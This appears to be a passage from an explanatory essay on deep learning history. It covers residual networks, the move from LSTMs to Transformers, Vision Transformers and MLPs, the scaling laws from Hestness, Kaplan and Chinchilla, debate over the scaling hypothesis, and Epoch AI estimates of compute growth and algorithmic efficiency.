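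The proof does not show how much this matters once training begins. But Balduzzi and colleagues chose starting values that avoid the problem, and in preliminary experiments these let them train networks of about 200 layers without skip connections. The residual connection was one way to give deep networks the usable gradient they needed.

### When the data, the objective or the optimizer fails

Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and got its training error below 0.1%, but it misclassified 7.93% of new images, against 6.43% for a 110-layer network. They blamed the small dataset, since 19.4 million parameters may be far too many for 50,000 images. The next year they rearranged the operations inside each block so that the shortcut passed its input on unchanged. A 1,001-layer network with this design misclassified 4.62% of new images from the same dataset,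 so the lack of data was probably only part of the problem.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, show how an objective can fail. One network produces images while another tries to distinguish them from real ones, so each network's objective changes whenever the other improves. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) describes BigGAN, which scored 8.7 on a measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 18.65 for an earlier design. But keeping both networks numerically stable did not prevent "eventual training collapse", and the best results came from letting the collapse happen late, after the model was already good. Extra training time therefore helps little. Next-token prediction has no opponent, and a model can lower its loss on new text only by predicting the text better.

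The optimizer is a more complicated case. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a batch of examples and moves all the parameters using one common step size. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, also tracks how large each parameter's gradients usually are and adjusts its step accordingly. Some researchers had reported that SGD could not train Transformer language models at all. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, tuned both optimizers carefully on a model with 160 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

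| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

Every run used 1.3 billion tokens, so the runs with the largest batches made only a sixteenth as many updates as those with the smallest. SGD largely caught up with Adam when it had more updates, and with batches of 16 it even beat Adam on a model with a billion parameters. But developers use large batches so that they can use many chips at once, and SGD gains very little from large batches. SGD is a weak idea in the sense that it takes much longer, and it became a serious handicap only when training moved to many chips in parallel.

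Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found the same pattern with text, images, human DNA and graphs. Adam overtakes SGD as batches grow. This happens at much larger batches for images, which fits He and colleagues' use of SGD to train their residual networks.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

At each step, the LSTM combines the new token with a summary of the earlier tokens and updates its memory. It computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on.

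An LSTM needs the result of step 499 to compute step 500, so a chip with thousands of processors cannot work on both at once. Developers can train on many separate passages in parallel, but the chip's memory limits how many, especially when the passages are long. LSTMs also have difficulty connecting distant tokens. If a pronoun refers to a name 50 tokens earlier, information about the name has to survive 50 updates of the LSTM's memory, and the gradient has to travel back through all of them. If the gates keep 90% of the memory each time, only about 0.5% remains, much as the signal disappeared when He and colleagues weakened their shortcuts. An LSTM can learn to hold a gate close to 1 for something important, but the signal it learns this from may be very faint at first.

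Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with the running memory. Their Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and uses learned matrices to turn it into three others, called a query, a key and a value. An attention layer then updates all the tokens with the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

The matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The layer multiplies each token's query with every token's key to score how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the values. The pronoun's query can match the name's key, so information about the name reaches the pronoun in one step, and the gradient travels back in one step, whether the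 name is five tokens away or 500.

During training, a Transformer can process every position in a passage at once, using a few large matrix multiplications, because the whole passage is already available. When it predicts the next token, it hides the later tokens so that each prediction uses only the tokens before it. Each layer needs a fixed number of consecutive operations regardless of the passage's length, while a recurrent layer needs one for every token.

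Attention does not always take less arithmetic than recurrence. For a passage of n tokens with vectors of length m, an attention layer takes on the order of n²·m operations and a recurrent layer n·m². With m = 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for 5,000 tokens. On long texts, attention's advantage comes from processing tokens in parallel and from the short path between distant tokens.

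The Transformer also uses the earlier fixes for the training signal. It has a residual connection around each attention layer and around the small network that processes each token afterwards, and it normalises the result. Vaswani and colleagues trained it with Adam. Dividing the attention scores by √d, where d is the length of the keys, also helps keep the gradient from vanishing. With keys of length 64, the scores of random vectors typically vary by about 8, and scores that large can push the softmax into a range where its gradient is close to zero. Dividing by 8 reduces the variation to about 1.

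Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on translation, using BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. From English to German, their smaller model scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training. GNMT, Google's LSTM-based system, scored 24.6 with seven times the compute, and several GNMT models combined scored 26.3 with about 55 times as much. From English to French, the smaller Transformer scored below GNMT, 38.1 to 39.9, but a larger one scored 41.8 with a sixth of GNMT's compute. These comparisons do not separate the effects of parallel processing and direct access, though they fit the later finding that the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute.

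### When data replaced built-in structure

Besides applying the same filters everywhere in an image, convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, left most of this out. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. They pretrained it on collections of labelled images of different sizes, then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on ImageNet. This was its accuracy there:

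| Pretraining images | Base model (86 million parameters) | Large model (307 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.15% | 87.12% |

Trained on ImageNet alone, the Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional residual networks, and its larger version did worse than its smaller one. It overtook them when trained on larger datasets, where the larger version's extra parameters became useful. In a controlled comparison on the largest dataset, it needed between a quarter and half as much compute as residual networks to reach the same accuracy.

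The model learned some of the image structure that convolution builds in. It attaches a vector to each patch to mark its position, and these vectors start with no information about the layout of the image. After training, neighbouring patches had similar vectors, and the pattern of the vectors showed the image's rows and columns. Supplying the two-dimensional layout by hand did not improve accuracy, which in a quick test with few labelled examples was 64.0% with that layout and 64.2% with a simple numbering of the patches.

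Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", but later work with convolutional networks suggests a narrower conclusion. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices from the previous decade into a purely convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision Transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on JFT-4B, a very large labelled image collection. Their networks matched the reported accuracy of Vision Transformers with similar compute budgets, reaching 90.4% on ImageNet. Enough data made the assumptions behind convolution unnecessary. Sutton's argument would suggest that they also became a handicap, but these results give no sign of that.

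A Vision Transformer still has some structure suited to images, since it works on patches and processes them all with the same parameters. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, removed this too. They used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every layer connects all its inputs to all its outputs. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, an MLP would see no difference. Bachmann and colleagues first trained MLPs only on each test's own training images, then pretrained others on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k. They compared both with ResNet-18, a small residual network without pretraining:

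| Accuracy on | MLP, no pretraining | MLP, pretrained | ResNet-18, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.4% | 82.6% | 75.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 31.2% | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet | 31.7% | 51.5% | 69.7% |

To get its CIFAR-10 scores, the MLP was pretrained on 240 times as many images as the ResNet was trained on, and the scores also benefit from averaging predictions over 100 crops of each test image. On ImageNet it was still 18 points behind the ResNet. Some of that gap may come from resolution, because the MLPs were given images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and the ResNet was not. Bachmann and colleagues also found that extra compute for MLPs should go more toward data than parameters. By their fit, 100 times the compute calls for about 20 times the examples and 5 times the parameters, whereas the usual split for Transformers is about ten times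 each.

Some of the knowledge missing from the architecture came from people rather than raw data. Bachmann and colleagues also trained on altered copies of the images, including mirrored and cropped versions. A smaller MLP pretrained on 12 million images reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with these copies and 69.9% without them. A person who mirrors a picture of a cat and keeps the label teaches the network that mirroring does not change what the picture shows. This supports Brooks's point that human knowledge can return through the data after designers take it out of the architecture.

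Bachmann and colleagues left out nearly everything specific to images but still needed the parts that keep the gradient usable. To train MLPs reliably at every size, they needed at least layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each layer, and their best models also had residual connections. More data can often make up for a missing inductive bias because the network's error keeps falling, even if slowly, but making a network larger cannot make up for a broken training signal. He and colleagues' plain 110-layer network misclassified more than 60% of CIFAR-10 images, while the residual version with the same number of parameters misclassified about 6%. The formula for loss does not cover the plain networks, because it applies only when more compute lowers the loss, and their loss went up.

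### Were the surviving designs simple?

Some evidence supports the claim that methods which scale tend to be simple. He and colleagues tried replacing the bare shortcut with more elaborate ones. The bare shortcut gave an error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10. LSTM-like gates controlling both the shortcut and the corrections gave 8.70% at best, and a small convolution on the shortcut gave 12.22%. The convolution has extra parameters and could have learned to copy its input exactly, so it did worse because it was harder to train. A test on a shallower network would have been misleading, because with 34 layers on ImageNet, the same kind of convolution had given a slightly lower error than the bare shortcut, 24.19% against 25.03%.

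Several of the simplest options lost to more complex ones, with plain networks losing to residual networks, SGD to Adam, and MLPs to Transformers and convolutional networks. The Transformer dropped recurrence and convolution, but it needs normalisation, position markers, several sets of attention weights in each layer and a learning rate that rises before it falls. Researchers removed assumptions about language and images while adding mechanisms to keep training stable and to use parallel hardware. Simple designs scaled only when they left the gradient a clear path, as the bare shortcut in residual networks did.

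## Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis, 2017–2022

Once researchers could train large networks reliably, they wanted to know how much they would gain from more data, parameters or compute. If the gains followed a regular curve, a laboratory could predict the result of a large training run from smaller ones. Three papers published between 2017 and 2022 reported such curves, and the last also showed that many laboratories were dividing their compute badly between larger models and more data.

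### Data and error at Baidu

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into random subsets, each about twice as large as the last, with the largest typically hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the network size that did best on held-out data. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

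Once a subset was large enough, the error followed a power law:

error = k·m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, and k and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Earlier theory had mostly predicted an exponent b of 0.5 or 1. The measured exponents were much smaller, so halving the error takes a lot of data:

| Task | Exponent b | Increase in data that halves the error |
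|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting characters | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because "error" means the loss in the two language tasks and the share of wrong predictions in the others. Even on the same images, the exponent rises from 0.309 to 0.488 when the network gets five guesses instead of one.

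Better architectures and optimizers lowered k but left the exponent b almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure, on word prediction and found the same exponent to within 1%. On character prediction, Adam gave a loss about 5% lower than SGD, with nearly the same exponent. At that exponent, achieving the same 5% reduction by adding data would take about 1.7 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the relative gains to carry over to large ones.

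The finding that architecture did not change the scaling exponent encouraged those who wanted to scale up, since it suggested that a laboratory with a mediocre architecture could always match a better one by using a fixed multiple of the data. But the language models tested were all recurrent. Later experiments showed that the LSTM, a recurrent network, falls further behind the Transformer as compute grows, so architecture can change the exponent. Small tests can also fail to show which design is better, because residual networks did no better than guessing when they had fewer than about 25 images per category.

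### Kaplan's rule for spending compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended these measurements from data to model size and compute. They trained Transformers at OpenAI on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary and word positions, and the datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each quantity as long as the others were not holding the model back:

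| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3.4% |

The network's shape mattered very little. A Transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, a gap that about 1.5 times as many parameters would close. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones, which is consistent with LSTMs having trouble using distant text.

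Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. Larger models learned more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. By their fit, the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, so ten times the compute calls for about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens.

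"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that its own laws could not all hold. At around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed, because the paper's rule for allocating compute added data so slowly. The paper conjectured that Transformers might have extracted all the reliable information in text by this point.

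Over the next two years, labs building large models mostly followed the advice to grow parameters faster than data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the rule at DeepMind with more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. At every budget, the loss had a clear minimum at an intermediate model size. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.49, where C is compute, so the best number of tokens grew about equally fast. Two other methods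 gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 for parameters. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has about three times as many parameters and is trained on about three times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually so that it is smallest at the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. This distortion would matter most at small compute budgets, where runs are short, and would favour smaller models that could train for longer. The best model size would then seem to grow faster with compute than it does. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than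 Hoffmann's, and the relation between compute and the best size curves slightly.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the loss to a formula with separate terms for parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. As before, E is the irreducible loss. The N term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the D term is the extra loss from limited training data. If a developer always splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the formula reduces to the earlier one for compute alone, with a scaling exponent of αβ/(α + β).

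These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the colours and positions of points in one of Hoffmann's charts. They refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent made the published fit worse. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann's other two methods. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with those methods.

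To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. This is what the formula predicts for the two models, with compute estimated at six operations per parameter per token:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
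| Extra loss from limited parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, published constants | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted loss, re-fitted constants | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher had plenty of parameters but too little training data. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, which hurt its performance a little, but training on more data more than made up for this. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also cost much less to run.

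Some of Chinchilla's improvement may have come from other changes. It used a newer optimizer, AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, which together clearly improved a test model with 680 million parameters. Its mix of training text was also slightly different. But Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted from earlier runs that a smaller model trained on more data would win, and they confirmed this in a separate small test. With 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.74 billion, which was close to the size Kaplan's rule recommended.

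### How much compute the mistake wasted

Gopher's developers could have reached the same predicted loss with about half the compute, according to the re-fitted constants, or about a quarter, according to the published ones. They could have done this without changing the architecture, by dividing compute optimally between model size and training data.

The waste would also have grown with scale. Under Kaplan's rule, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, so in the long run the extra loss from limited data falls as about C^-0.10. With the best split of compute between model size and data, it falls as about C^-0.18. A poor rule for allocating compute can therefore lower the scaling exponent, just as a poor architecture can.

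Some laboratories did even worse, hardly increasing the data at all. Whether more parameters could have made up for the missing data depends on which constants are used. With the published constants, no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla's predicted loss, however large it was. A model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match it with the re-fitted constants, but would need nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

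Forecasts need some care for the same reason. The two estimates of the irreducible loss, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by more than the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla do. Forecasts also depend on the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one on a large collection of training runs. Both explain more than 99% of the variation in loss, but Hoffmann's has about three times the error when extrapolated to larger models.

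Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train some smaller models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a 2024 result that developers should use fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality.

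### Why the exponent depends on the data

Hestness and colleagues suspected that the exponent depends mainly on the problem and its data. Kaplan and colleagues mention simple statistical models that may explain why. In these models, the exponent is very roughly one divided by the number of relevant features in the data.

Suppose the right answer to a question depends smoothly on d features, each between 0 and 1. A simple learner answers each new question by copying the answer to the most similar training example. If n examples are spread evenly, the distance to the nearest one is proportional to n^(−1/d), and so is the typical error. Doubling the data therefore halves the error when there is one feature, but with ten features, halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data, because the learner has to halve the spacing between examples in all ten directions.

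Taken literally, the model implies that text has 10 or 11 relevant features, given Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 for data, and that photographs have about three, given Hestness's 0.309. Both numbers are implausibly low. Neural networks do more than copy the nearest example, and loss and classification error need not grow in proportion to distance. The model is more useful for explaining why networks with different architectures could have the same exponent on the same data and a different one on other data. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws.

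If this picture is roughly right, a better method could still improve the exponent by ignoring features that do not matter. A network with rotation built in does not need examples of every object at every angle, so its training data has one less direction to cover. This may be why Cranmer guessed that networks without the symmetries of physics need exponentially more data.

Another possibility is to choose the data. Hestness and colleagues suggested filtering training sets to beat the power law, and in 2022 Sorscher and colleagues proposed doing so by pruning, or discarding the less useful examples. A simple case shows why this could help so much. Suppose a hidden point divides a line into two classes, one on each side. Twenty random labelled examples typically locate the point to within about a tenth of the line. If each example instead comes from the middle of the remaining interval, it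 halves the uncertainty, and 20 examples locate the point to within a millionth of the line.

The error in the second procedure falls exponentially with the number of examples, far faster than any power law. But the procedure requires knowing which examples are informative, which is much harder for language than for points on a line. Those examples must also exist. If the learner can only choose from examples already collected at random, it needs about a million of them to find one that close to the hidden point. So selection saves labels and training compute, but it still requires a large supply of raw data.

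### From lower loss to general ability

GPT-4 strengthened the evidence for the weak scaling hypothesis, which holds that loss falls predictably with compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without looking at its early results, OpenAI used this curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on the company's own code.

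Supporters of the strong hypothesis infer that models will gain general abilities as their loss falls. Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, based this inference largely on GPT-3. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its architecture was already old, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. Yet given a few examples of a new task in the prompt, it could often do the task without further training. Branwen called this meta-learning and pointed out that nobody had built it in.

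The essay also suggests how scale could produce such abilities. Early in training, the easiest way for a network to predict the sums in its text is to memorise them. A large collection of text contains too many different sums to memorise, so a general procedure for addition eventually predicts better and takes up less of the network. The same pressure could favour general procedures for learning new tasks. This explanation of why large and varied data might lead to generalisation is plausible, but the essay does not test it.

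Branwen estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. This overstates the fall, because the first number is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In the same units as GPT-3's loss, GPT-2's was about 2.3, so GPT-3 lowered it by about a quarter. Correcting the mistake helps Branwen's case, since the same impressive change in behaviour came from a smaller fall in loss.

In May 2022, Branwen's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reported that "the curves have not bent". The same month, Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote in a famous Twitter post that the game was over and that it was all about scale now. But his list of remaining work included better use of compute, smarter memory and innovative data as well as bigger models.

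### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord sees a paradox in these curves because AI has improved very quickly, even though the laws that encouraged companies to invest describe terrible returns. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.05 means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needed grew so fast. OpenAI increased training compute by about 70 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and people in most other fields would expect a great deal from 70 times the resources.

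This calculation treats zero as the target and ignores the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance above the irreducible loss might be a more meaningful measure, and by that measure the returns look much better. The Chinchilla formula gives a compute exponent between 0.15 and 0.18, depending on the constants, so halving this distance takes about 50 to 90 times the compute. A 70-fold increase, divided well between model size and data, would therefore roughly halve it. Returns still diminish, but a company that can afford several such increases has reason to make them.

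A model's usefulness may also depend on small differences in loss. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. It completes the task 35% of the time, which makes it hardly usable. If the probability rises to 0.99, it succeeds 90% of the time and may be worth a lot of money. Its loss on those tokens has fallen by less than 0.1, and if such tokens make up 1% of the test text, the average loss falls by only about 0.001.

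Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.03 to 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but its average score on the MMLU benchmark was 7.6 points higher. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32% and Gopher scored 37%. A lower average loss does not guarantee better performance on every task, and a laboratory cannot tell from the loss curve alone which tasks will improve.

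Ord accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and thinks this explains why people such as Sutskever and Amodei were impressed by the scaling laws. Models were still so cheap in 2020 that a large company could pay for thousands of times more compute, and the possible benefits were enormous. Ord also argues that such inefficient scaling leaves room for a different method with much better returns, since people learn from far less data than models do. This is a good reason to keep looking for better ideas even if buying more compute remains profitable.

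### Does the loss on ordinary text predict anything else?

The laws describe loss on text similar to the training data, which may not show how models handle new situations. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. Loss was higher on these texts, but it fell nearly in parallel with loss on familiar text as the models grew. A model's loss on these texts depended almost entirely on its loss on familiar text, and hardly at all on its depth or how long it had trained.

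Larger models also did better on books and encyclopaedias, which is good evidence that they were not merely learning the habits of Reddit users. However, the extra loss on this unfamiliar text did not shrink as the models grew, and even rose very slowly, so larger models were no better at transferring what they had learned. Books and encyclopaedias are also fairly close to ordinary web pages, so we can infer little from this result about problems unlike anything in the training data.

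### Can anyone test the strong hypothesis?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the strong hypothesis untestable so far because its supporters expect new abilities to appear suddenly and unpredictably. If an ability doesn't appear, supporters can always say the model was too small. *The Scaling Hypothesis* practically concedes this point. Its author asks what larger models would learn, answers "I don't know", and adds that nobody else seems to know either.

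Some of the suddenness may come from how researchers score their tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work on arithmetic by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that apparent jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In the ten-token task, a new ability also seems to appear suddenly if researchers count only completed tasks. As the probability of each correct token rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the success rate goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

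This helps supporters of the strong hypothesis in one respect, because an ability is easier to forecast if the underlying improvement is smooth. Even so, a group of 73 forecasters who tried to predict ability directly were too cautious. They were forecasting the best MMLU score by a given date, not for a given amount of compute, and expected 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored higher than that in March 2022.

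Sceptics have also made testable forecasts. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepted that larger models would write more convincingly but predicted that they would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning but achieved little. Language models have since solved Olympiad problems, so the forecast was wrong about what they would become. Whether it was wrong about scaling alone is less clear, because the laboratories also added reinforcement learning after pretraining.

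## How much progress came from compute and how much from ideas, 2012–2026

A scaling law describes how results change when a laboratory scales up one method and changes nothing else. In practice, laboratories trained larger models every year while also changing the architecture, the optimizer and the data. To estimate how much each contributed, researchers need to measure the growth in compute and the improvement in methods separately. Compute is easier to measure, because they can estimate it from a model's parameters and training tokens, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

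### The growth of training compute

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models, such as those that are highly cited, set a record or have many users. In May 2024, its *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that the compute used to train these models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Training compute for the largest models grew faster until about 2018, then at roughly the same rate. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale them up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they had to build large dedicated clusters.

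This trend fits the best-known models well. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3's. Larger runs may well exist, since there is little public data on closed models after early 2025.

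Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate. If laboratories stopped increasing their spending on each run, compute per run would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, and a fivefold increase would take four years instead of one.

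AI labs have also lengthened their training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the scaling since 2018. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense.

The supply of chips also limits how fast compute can grow. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on the world's total supply. Sustaining fourfold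 growth would require investment in AI chips and data centres, already close to a trillion dollars a year, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Power is a slower-moving constraint. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and a new gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

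### Measuring methods in units of compute

Researchers can express an improvement in methods as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 4 means that the new method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the compute. This gain can change with scale, so it means little without the compute budget or performance level at which it was measured.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this idea to image classification. They started from AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. On ImageNet, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch, noted when each one reached this score, and multiplied the arithmetic per image by the number of images it had processed:

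| Network | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months since 2012. Moore's law would have made the same computation about 11 times cheaper over that period. Much of the efficiency gain came from learning more from each image. GoogLeNet did over twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the data, so it used less compute overall.

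The 44-fold figure depends on arbitrary details. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly rather than in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, though it made no meaningful difference to their final accuracy.

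Hernandez and Brown suspected that 44 was too low because their measurements began with AlexNet. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more. Historical data therefore tends to leave out the weakest ideas, since nobody trains them to modern performance.

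### The estimate of 22,000

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead of retraining old models. They collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, along with their sizes and amounts of training data. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

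L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. The rates g and h measure how quickly better methods make parameters and data, respectively, more effective. Since compute is proportional to N times D, methods improve at a total rate of g + h. The main version leaves out the irreducible loss, which Ho and colleagues could not estimate well from their data.

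"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this result from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give the same 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 and compare it with a ten-million-fold increase in compute.

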